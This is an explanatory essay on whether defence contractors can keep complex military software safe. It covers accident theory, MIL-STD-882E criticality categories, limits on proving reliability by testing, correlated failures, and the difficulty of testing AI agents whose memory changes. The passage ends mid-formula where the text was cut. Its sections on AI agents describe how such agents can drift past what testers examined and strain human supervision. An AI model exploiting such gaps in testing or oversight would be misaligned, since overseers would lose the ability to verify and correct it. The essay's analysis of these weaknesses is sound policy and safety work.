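# Can defence contractors be expected to keep complex software safe when they do not fully understand it?

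## Who builds military software, who checks it, and what it means not to understand it

Armed forces run aircraft, missiles, ships and command networks on software, much of it bought from private companies. A fault in that software can kill its operators or nearby civilians. Some newer products contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The military buyer often cannot explain what such a product will do in every situation, and sometimes the supplier cannot either. This raises the question of whether the supplier can still be expected to find, test and control the dangers before use. Researchers have asked a similar question about nuclear plants, airliners and other hazardous technology, and have reached opposite answers. Most of the public evidence on military software is American and British, because those two countries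 publish inquiries and audits.

### From requirement to use

The US Army's augmented-reality headset for combat troops, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, involved most of the kinds of organisation that build and check military software. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, trace its history for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that favours tighter rules on military AI. The Army wanted the headset to help soldiers interpret what lies within and beyond their line of sight, and the latest prototypes use AI to detect, track and classify objects.

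A requirement like that goes to a programme office, the military team that buys a system, manages its contract and accepts delivery. In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion. This made Microsoft the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract and answers to the buyer for the whole system. Primes rarely build everything themselves. Subcontractors supply parts under contracts with the prime, so the programme office has little direct control over them. Anduril Industries, a maker of autonomous weapons, joined the headset programme to fit its own data platform into the device, and in 2025 it replaced Microsoft as lead contractor.

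AI often adds another firm to the chain. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. The software company Applied Intuition led one of the successful entries, and it plans to use a model from OpenAI to turn spoken commands into instructions a machine can read. Applied Intuition is the integrator, a firm that builds a product around software or an AI model made by someone else, and OpenAI is the AI developer. The integrator knows how its own code calls the model, but it did not train the model.

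Developers run engineering tests on their own work. In operational testing, which comes later, typical users try the system in realistic conditions. In the United States, a separate Pentagon office oversees this testing for major weapons. The headset did badly in operational testing. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it in the field. In 2023, when the Army had spent about $1.5 billion, Congressman Robert Wittman disclosed at a hearing that most of the soldiers who tested the headset had reported at least one physical impairment.

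Some danger remains after any amount of testing. A named official has to accept this residual risk on the government's behalf, and in American practice, more serious risks require a more senior official. The contractor supplies much of the analysis that the official reads. The unit that operates the system had no part in any of these decisions but has to live with the consequences.

Knowledge can be lost whenever one party hands work over to another. During a Navy exercise off California, crews struggled to manoeuvre drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies and steered by Anduril's software, and the Navy ordered a safety stand-down. The problem was in how two contractors' software worked together. Anduril told reporters that it later fixed the problem.

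### What adequate practice would look like

"Safe" is too vague a word to hold evidence against. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to death, injury or damage, and adequate practice towards hazards comes down to five things that an outsider could check:

1. Before use, someone looks for the hazards of the whole system in the conditions where people will use it.
2. Evidence that a second person could examine backs each claim of safety.
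3. The official who accepts the residual risk knows what it is.
4. The supplier tells users where the system stops being trustworthy, in terms they can act on.
5. Users report faults, and somebody with the power to change the software fixes them.

None of the five items on the list requires complete understanding. A firm could use a component it cannot explain and still meet them all, provided it has found out where the component goes wrong and told the right people. A clean record isn't required either, since a careful supplier can have an accident and luck can keep a careless one from having any for twenty years.

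### Three ways of not understanding software

People who call a military system a "black box" may mean any of three quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes the buyer cannot inspect how the software works. In September 2025 an Army memo listed "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others had developed. The Army could not control what users saw or did, which officials attributed to the system's black-box nature. The Army later said it had mitigated the problems immediately. The suppliers may have understood their product well, and the buyer could have too if it had access to the software's workings and people able to use that access. There is reason to doubt that the Pentagon has either. According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, found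 that contractors tended to leave even basic details of their algorithms out of the unit's worksheets, and that the department lacked the staff and tools to check compliance.

In other systems, someone understands each part but nobody understands the whole. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that the landing legs gave off spurious signals, as expected, when they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had learned from colleagues that such a signal meant the craft was on the ground, so their program shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs, engines and software all worked to specification. The paper uses the case to distinguish reliability, which a part can have by itself, from safety, which belongs to the system. The case is also why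 the first of the five requirements includes the words "whole system". More access would not have helped, because nobody had the job of asking how the legs would affect the software.

The developer of a learned component may be unable to explain its behaviour even with full access to the product. In 2021 the Air Force tested a target-recognition system that correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time. Its accuracy had fallen sharply because the test footage came from a different angle than the training footage. A reviewer could have read every line of code the programmers wrote without finding this problem, because none of them had written a rule about camera angles. Testers can discover such a dependence only if they think to try the right conditions.

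An integrator that puts another company's model into a classified network can end up with all three problems in one product.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The theoretical case for doubt goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopaedia entry on his theory, describes two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts share equipment, feed back on one another and can be monitored only indirectly, so two small failures can combine in a way no designer foresaw. Coupling is tight when processes cannot be delayed, steps must follow a fixed order and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening.

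Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the operators could have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow concludes that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident like this, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. He argues that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems when the possible harm is catastrophic. He lists software failures among the newer cases that the theory might explain.

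Perrow's claim covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. He holds that far more accidents come from ordinary component failures, which people could have prevented. He puts Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* outside his category because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He blames production pressure, investigators with an interest in faulting the operators, and arrangements that leave the public to bear the consequences. His argument therefore does little to excuse a contractor who pleads complexity after an accident, unless the contractor had done the ordinary things right. The category is also hard to apply. Researchers in the rival school wrote in 1987 that Bhopal and Chernobyl did meet Perrow's criteria.

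### The organisations that hardly ever failed

That school began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s with the political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist turned social scientist Gene Rochlin, and Karlene Roberts, a specialist in organisational behaviour. They had noticed that some organisations hardly ever failed, although by Perrow's reasoning they should have. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, says they picked their cases in advance for good performance: air traffic control, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two US Navy aircraft carriers.

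*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crew of the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* had to set four arresting-gear engines by hand for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. By April 1987 the ship had taken 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and its records showed no aircraft lost to a setting error. As many as a dozen people might be listening in on each setting. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger, and nobody would punish him for being wrong. The crew managed this although almost all of its members changed every forty months and probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks involved. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist associated with these researchers, and his colleagues later condensed such findings into five habits: preoccupation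 with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise, meaning that whoever knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank.

The carrier study is good evidence that people can run a dangerous system safely when no individual understands all of it, but it is not evidence about parts that nobody understands. Leveson and colleagues point to La Porte's own remark, in a later paper, that the people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", though that knowledge was spread among many of them. The technology had also changed slowly, and in peacetime a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. The Berkeley group studied operators, who repeated the same task thousands of times and saw the result within seconds. A contractor that designs software and hands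 it over gets no comparable feedback unless reports come back from the field.

In the carrier study, risks to crew and equipment visibly rose when the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was slow to admit it was not ready.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found that high reliability theory explained the accidents and near misses less well than the other theory did. No American weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support high reliability theory, but Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives, some of them from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

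Sagan devotes one chapter to the nuclear-armed bomber that crashed near the Thule base in Greenland in 1968. The Air Force had kept bombers circling there so that, if the base's warning radar went silent, the crew could see whether it had been attacked. This safeguard put nuclear weapons where an accident could most easily have been mistaken for the start of a war. In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan argued more generally that redundant safety devices, added as backups in case something fails, often produce hidden common-mode failures in a complex organisation, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. The psychologist James Reason saw a related problem, that many layers of defences make a system opaque to the people who control it.

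Sagan also added motive to Perrow's account. The commands and agencies that handled the weapons had their own interests to protect, so training suffered, and they often learned the wrong lessons from accidents or none at all. This matters directly for the fifth requirement above, because a fault report embarrasses somebody.

The Berkeley researchers complained that Sagan had made a straw man of them. Bourrier credits Sagan with first presenting the two bodies of work as rivals and with labelling them "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Rochlin had already worried that the phrase "high reliability" would suggest an absolute standard of performance, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. On this account, the group described how certain organisations achieve rare results but never promised that others could copy them. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for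 judging what to expect from a defence contractor.

Leveson and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, raise a more damaging objection. They observe that Sagan's near misses can be read as proof of either luck or sturdy defences, since each stopped short of disaster. Neither theory specifies which reading is right. The dispute continued in 2009, when Perrow repeated that such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices, according to his opponents' summary in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009).

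Leveson and her co-authors, who are mostly engineers and advocate a method of their own, think both sides treat a system's complexity and coupling as fixed, when designers choose them. Air traffic control is safe in large part because its designers divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far apart. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and that it works better to remove the hazard, strip out needless complexity, or add an interlock that physically blocks a dangerous action. They acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job the customer wants.

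### The hopeful answer and the doubtful one

An optimist could make a strong case from this. Safety has never depended on one person understanding the whole system. Designers decide how tightly the parts connect, and a firm that cannot predict how a learned component will behave can still keep it from controlling anything dangerous, or use it only in conditions the firm has tested. Even Perrow thinks most accidents are preventable. If this is right, the public can reasonably expect contractors to keep complex software safe, and when they fail, it should look first for skipped steps and bad incentives.

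The doubter replies that defence software lacks nearly all the conditions that made the hopeful cases work. The technology changes quickly, the buyer wants an efficient and tightly connected design, and forces at war cannot wait for good conditions. Some hazards come from interactions that nobody can list in advance, and each added safeguard creates new interactions. The organisations that handled nuclear weapons had as strong a reason to be careful as any could have, yet Sagan still found close calls and unlearned lessons. A company under pressure from deadlines and its share price is unlikely to do better by trying harder.

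Both sides agree that neglect causes accidents but disagree about what happens when a firm does the work properly, so another example of a firm cutting corners does little to settle the dispute. The doubter's case would be stronger if firms that met all five requirements still had serious accidents from interactions they could not have foreseen, and weaker if complex, changing systems stayed in service for a long time without serious harm.

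### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

Governments open inquiries after people have died and seldom study software that worked. Perrow describes how investigators blame the conditions they find at the scene of an accident, while no one visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. After the gas leak that killed thousands at Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that had the same catastrophic potential, but each time the other circumstances that made Bhopal so deadly were absent.

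Hindsight further distorts our view of these cases. American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it, too, had a gas leak. They returned afterwards and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

Research on success has the opposite bias because it studies organisations chosen for having done well. Leveson and colleagues point out that this cannot show that the organisations' habits caused their good record. Failing organisations may have had the same habits. Secrecy makes evidence about the military even scarcer. For example, the close calls Sagan described had stayed in classified files for decades.

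A disaster report can show how a failure happened and who could have stopped it, but not how often contractors fail. Calculating that rate requires a count of comparable systems that operated without causing harm, which armed forces do not publish. Pairs of cases are therefore more useful than single ones, especially when two suppliers had similar software and deadlines and only one got into trouble.

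## The steps that are supposed to show software is safe, and how much testing can prove

An American contractor that has to show a weapon is safe usually follows the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers hardware and software from first design to disposal, but binds a company only through a contract. If the contract names the standard and nothing else, the company must follow its definitions and general requirements, which include looking for hazards in the system's interfaces and intended surroundings. A programme office that also wants a separate analysis of how several systems might endanger one another has to order that task specifically.

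The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says the amendment, Change 1, added civilian harm to the text and made some minor edits, and lists no change to the software tables. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. Revision F would follow only if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved it. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current edition. The software tables therefore date from May 2012, before neural networks became the dominant method of image recognition.

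### From a hazard to a signature

The contractor and the programme office first agree how they will manage hazards, then look for hazards and log each one in a tracking system that both can open. They rate each hazard's severity and probability. "Catastrophic", the worst severity, covers anything that could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, or cost $10 million or more. Probability runs from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A catastrophic hazard is High if it is likely to occur at some time in an item's life, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium if it is improbable.

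The team then reduces the risk using methods that the standard ranks in order of preference. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, engineered devices such as interlocks, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. Where people could die, programmes should avoid relying only on signs, procedures and training. Once the team has checked that its measures work, an official accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A representative of the users must also formally agree to Serious and High risks.

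A sufficiently senior official can accept any level of risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate official is willing to accept without further measures, and the risk matrix mostly determines how senior that official must be.

Software does not fit this scheme well. Engineers can use the record of earlier valves to estimate how often a new one will stick, but a new program has no such record. The standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, so it replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over dangerous hardware. It sorts software into five control categories, from autonomous to no safety impact. Control category and severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software must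 undergo. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing, while index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing.

### A gun that takes advice

Suppose an armoured vehicle carries a gun, a camera and a machine-learning module that marks enemy vehicles in the camera's picture. The hazard is that the module marks a friendly vehicle or a bus as an enemy and the gun fires on it. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic however the crew uses the module. The control category depends on how the developer describes the module's role.

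| Role of the module | Control category | Criticality index | Analysis required, besides in-depth safety testing | Risk level if the work is left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and fires; nothing can intervene in time | 1, autonomous | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Aims and fires; an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
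| Proposes a target; a gunner completes the command, with redundant independent safeguards | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
| Gives information to a gunner, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 4, influential | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Medium |

The module is the same in all four rows and makes the same mistakes, but the top row requires analysis of the design and the code, and the bottom row does not. If the programme leaves required work undone, it records a High risk in the top row and a Medium risk in the bottom one. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a High risk goes to the service's acquisition executive for acceptance, while a programme manager can accept a Medium one. The users' representative has to agree to the acceptance of a High risk, but not a Medium one.

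A gunner who checks each target will catch some errors, and it is better if the software cannot fire the weapon itself. But the gunner needs independent information to check the software against, and he has little of it if he sees the target only as a box on the same camera picture, with three seconds to decide. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. A programme could measure how often gunners reject a wrong cue, but the control categories do not depend on that rate.

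A strict safety engineer could refuse to use the bottom row at all, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the standard elsewhere reserves that term for accidents of the two milder severities. Information that could get people killed is "safety-critical", which suggests category 3, with its redundant, independent safeguards. Some displays belong in category 2, if the operator must respond to them at once to prevent an accident. But the matrix has a box for category 4 with catastrophic severity, which programmes were evidently meant to use. A programme office in a hurry can therefore choose the less demanding reading and defend it from the text.

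### What a learned component does to the required analysis

A cautious programme office might assign the gun to index 1 anyway, but its contractor would then have little to examine in much of the required analysis.

The analysis starts from written requirements, such as a rule that the gun must not fire while its barrel points into a forbidden sector. But nobody can write down what a mud-covered truck looks like in rain, so the module learns that from training pictures. A reviewer who reads only the requirements document will therefore miss most of what determines the module's behaviour.

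Safety engineers also trace code to requirements. Each requirement should have code that implements it, and code that serves no requirement is suspect. A trained network consists largely of numbers, often millions of them, and none corresponds to a particular requirement.

Testers of ordinary programs measure coverage, meaning which lines and branches their tests have run, because a line that has never run may hide a fault. This measure is much less useful for a typical image-recognition network, which does the same arithmetic on every picture. A single test image can run all the code, so the contractor can report full coverage without knowing how the network will handle the next picture. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as recording which artificial neurons respond. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*,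 judge these substitutes imperfect and hard to interpret for large language models.

Changes are also harder to control. In a conventional program, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one part, and retest that part and the parts connected to it. Retraining can change every number in the network, so a contractor that corrects the module's mistakes about trucks may make it worse at recognising ambulances.

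Only the analysis of architecture still works, because it concerns what the module connects to and what it can set in motion. An ordinary interlock that stops the gun from firing into a forbidden sector has written requirements, traceable code and branches that tests can cover. The contractor can do the full index 1 work on the interlock and rely on it even without understanding the module. This is the optimist's point about designers' choices, and the standard supports it by preferring engineered devices to training. The interlock won't stop the gun from firing at a bus in a sector where firing is allowed.

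Army safety officials know about the problem. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile command, described the current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to systems with AI. It listed the areas where problems arise: the choice of data, the coverage of dangerous situations in training, the trimming of a model to make it smaller, the independence of training from testing, and the monitoring of the system in use. The command had begun to rewrite its software safety regulation, and AI was among the subjects for revision F. The Pentagon has separate guidance on machine learning and level of rigour. Slides from a conference of the NDIA, the defence industry's trade association, name that guidance as one basis for a Pentagon training course.

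Mutuel's preferred supplement is system-theoretic process analysis, which starts with a system's commands rather than its breakdowns. Analysts ask how each command could be dangerous if it never comes, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or stops too soon. For the gun, this would identify a missed attacker, a bus marked as a target, a cue that arrives after friendly troops have moved into view, and a box that stays on the screen after the target has gone. All of these can happen without anything breaking. When the Army applied the method to a family of future aircraft, it found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. Mutuel calls the approach an avenue and "not a complete solution". It can identify situations to test, but the contractor still has to find out what the module does in them.

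### British arguments and American reviews

British practice relies less on a matrix. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor produces a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. This helps with learned components, because the supplier can offer whatever evidence suits the component and must explain why trials in one place support a claim about another. But an author can start from the conclusion and collect support for it. A Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

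In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They cover the whole life of a system, including the data and training that the American software tables omit, and make senior people answerable for using the system responsibly. The existing safety rules still apply, so a supplier with a learned component still has to make its safety argument.

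The United States also requires a special review for some autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions and includes guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in case of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain each waiver within 30 days, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The summary has not yet been peer-reviewed.

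The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that cannot choose and engage targets by themselves in any mode. The description that lowered the gun's criticality index would therefore also exempt it from the senior review. Few weapons seem to have gone through this review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required it for any weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By August 2023 an official had told the same outlet that the process had started, but would not name a system.

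The 2023 directive may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, it ordered that the directive be revised within 90 days, by 3 September, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders would struggle to tell what a looser version had changed.

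### How many clean trials are enough

With requirements, tracing and coverage weakened, the case for the gun's module rests heavily on testing. Simple arithmetic limits what testing can prove.

Suppose the module makes a dangerous error in a fraction *p* of its encounters. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below *p* must run enough trials that a module with an error rate of *p* would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. This takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

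To show an error rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. That target is not strict, since 50 guns each examining 200 objects a day could meet it and still make one dangerous error a day across the force. To show a rate of one in a million, the standard's rough mark for "Improbable", testers would need three million trials with no failure.

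The trials must also be independent and representative. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but those pictures show the same few vehicles in the same light. A module that gets one right will probably get the next right too, so the testers have in effect run only a handful of trials. The Air Force's trouble with camera angles shows that even a large number of trials can prove little if they are unrepresentative. Enemies make the problem worse because they look for conditions in which the module fails and create them.

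Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that software meets this target, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish reliability at this level. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that, for someone with no other knowledge of a program, a long run without failure gives only about an even chance that it will run as long again without failing.

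All four were writing about ordinary code. Airliners fly safely on software that nobody has tested for a billion hours, because engineers combine tests with analysis, simple designs, backups and long experience. Learned components do not increase the amount of testing needed to prove safety by tests alone, but they take away much of the other evidence that engineers have used to make up for missing tests.

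An update can mean that testing has to start again. The 30,000 trials were run on the old module, and the contractor can count them towards the new one only with an argument that it behaves the same way in the respects that matter. That is hard to argue after retraining. The Pentagon now wants new frontier AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. To meet that deadline, testers starting on the first day would have to complete 1,000 independent trials a day to support even the 1-in-10,000 claim.

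Using the software in a new theatre also makes earlier test evidence less relevant, even if the software hasn't changed. Trials in a Californian desert don't represent a Baltic winter, where the vehicles and civilians are different. Some of the evidence may still apply, such as how the module handles a dirty lens. The buyer needs someone who can tell which evidence does, and few people can when nobody knows why the module behaves as it does.

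### Whether two programs fail together

Building two modules can reduce the testing a contractor needs, provided the modules fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 encounters, both will then fail together only once in 100 million. Supporting the first figure for each module takes far fewer trials than testing for the second directly.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs.

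Six versions never failed, and each of the others gave correct answers more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs on which more than one version failed, given their individual failure rates, would have been only about 130. Programmers who had never met had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

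Supporters of the technique objected that students working on a small problem were a poor stand-in for professionals working under tighter rules. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions of their program did not fail independently, and that nobody should assume independence elsewhere without evidence. Joint failures were still rare, so a second version can be worth having, but the contractor cannot multiply the two failure rates and offer the result as proof. Sagan made the same objection to backup safety devices, and Knight and Leveson's experiment supports it with measurements.

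There are several ways to make that mistake with the gun. Two recognition modules from different firms may have learned from the same public pictures. The gunner, who counts as a safeguard under the control categories, may be looking through the same camera in the same fog. A radar, or a radio signal that identifies friendly vehicles, is a better second source because it is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the camera.

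### Software that chooses its own next step

Military buyers have begun to order AI agents, in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps and decides for itself which tools and sources to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and it promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined what such a promise could mean. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that these rest on eight assumptions:

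- Testers can describe the limits of what the system might do.
- They can specify its inputs in advance.
- The other systems it connects to form a fixed set.
- Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process.
- Results stay valid until somebody declares a change.
- The system's objective stays the same from the planning of the test through to its end.
- A component behaves in the assembled system much as it did alone.
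- A human operator has the understanding, authority and time to step in.

Agents weaken all eight, according to Richard and colleagues. Some of the problems directly affect the calculations. Each step an agent takes is the starting point for the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different plan. Two military staffs that give an agent the same problem can therefore receive different answers. Errors along such a chain also depend on one another, so a tester who treats them as independent will be too confident.

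An agent with a memory can also change while its version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains a picture of shipping from one naval watch to the next. It hands over its earlier guesses along with real observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The guesses affect what the agent does next, but they were not in its memory when testers examined it. Because nobody has altered the software, the usual procedure does not require a new test. The testers could freeze the memory, but then the agent could no longer do the job the Navy bought it for.

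Richard and colleagues think the broad claim that an agent is safe for command work lacks support, but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods behind them mature. A contractor might show that the agent behaves acceptably within a defined mission envelope, meaning a limited set of tasks and conditions. It might assess every step the agent took, because the final answer can look right even after an unsafe step. Rules enforced while the agent runs could restrict which tools it uses. Repeated runs could show the buyer how widely the results vary, as well as their average. Some of the evidence would have to come from use in service, so the researchers want test results to carry conditions under which they expire and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty.

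Their evidence comes from published and documented practice, and they did not test a fielded agent. They also excluded older kinds of machine learning, so their findings do not apply directly to a module like the gun's. They identified the assumption about human supervision but did not assess whether anyone can satisfy it. This gap matters because people often demand less of software when a human supervises it.

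### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, say they think the problem goes beyond outdated test methods. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they mean that technologists have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering, weakened their meanings, and used them to make military AI look as if it had met standards it has not.

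Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr gave experts the job of estimating how large a risk is, and society, through its institutions, the job of deciding how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that he did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union. In their view, AI developers now do both jobs themselves and cite a race with China as the reason to accept more risk. They argue that weapons and systems that support targeting decisions should have to meet the established thresholds, and that general-purpose AI models deserve no exception.

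Those who favour more flexible standards have several replies. The White House argues that some procedures delay useful equipment without making it safer. Delay can also harm soldiers who go without a system that would have protected them. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more technical case, though it came out before Khlaaf and Myers West's paper and so does not answer it directly. It recommends broader test safety policies for AI and autonomous systems, because a crash during the trial of an uncrewed aircraft does not put a pilot's life at risk. Testers could then try more and learn more at the same cost.

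That argument is sound for the test range, but it does not justify a lower safety standard for people near the weapon once troops are using it, and CNAS does not claim otherwise. Several of its other proposals would demand more of suppliers. CNAS wants contracts to require companies to disclose how they designed a system and which parts use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". It also wants explicit guidance that turns general principles into measures a tester can check. Flexibility of this kind changes how a contractor produces evidence. AI Now's criticism is strongest where flexibility means fielding the system with less evidence. A revision of Directive 3000.09 that shortened testing would be a clear example.

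Khlaaf and Myers West overstate how strict the older rules are when they describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk. Its current edition sets no fixed limit, only risk levels that determine who must sign off, and it lets programmes replace its tables with approved versions of their own. In 2012, long before anyone offered the Pentagon a large language model, the standard already treated software that only advises a human more leniently. AI companies may be taking advantage of weak thresholds, but these already existed in American military practice.

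The sharpest disagreement is over whether to judge the software against human performance. Defenders of military AI often argue that a system need only do better than the soldier it assists, since gunners also shoot at the wrong vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander choosing between gunners with the module and gunners without it can hardly ignore which group makes fewer fatal mistakes. But an average doesn't show how the mistakes cluster. Tired gunners make individual mistakes in different places, whereas every gun with the same module will misidentify the same unfamiliar type of ambulance. A contractor that relies on the human comparison should therefore have to report how badly the whole fleet could fail at once, as well as how often a single gun fails.

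## What contracts and deadlines reward

Safety analysis and trials cost money and take months, and the contract determines who pays for them. A firm with competent engineers and a sound safety standard in its contract can still lose money by following the engineers' advice.

### Who pays for a fault found late

Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the firm's allowable costs and pays a fee. This suits development work that nobody can price in advance. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm gets an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun. An incentive-fee contract makes part of the profit depend on a result, such as the final cost or the delivery date.

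Many contracts mix these arrangements. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, the makers of the F-35 fighter and its engine receive a base profit set as a percentage of cost. They can earn more by finding savings, and the contract may also add fees or penalties based on performance, such as whether they deliver on time.

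Suppose a firm is about to deliver armoured vehicles with the camera-guided gun, and finds a fault in the interlock that stops the gun from firing into a forbidden sector. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays for the repair, so the firm has little reason to resist it. But the firm also had little reason to find the fault earlier, because the government pays for rework whenever it happens. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm gains by finding faults while they are cheap to fix, but a repair in the last month reduces its profit. It will be tempted to call the fault tolerable, or to claim that the specification never covered it. If the contract also includes a fee for on-time delivery, the repair costs the firm that fee too.

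A firm that looks only at money will make the repair when

*r* × *L* > *C* + *D*

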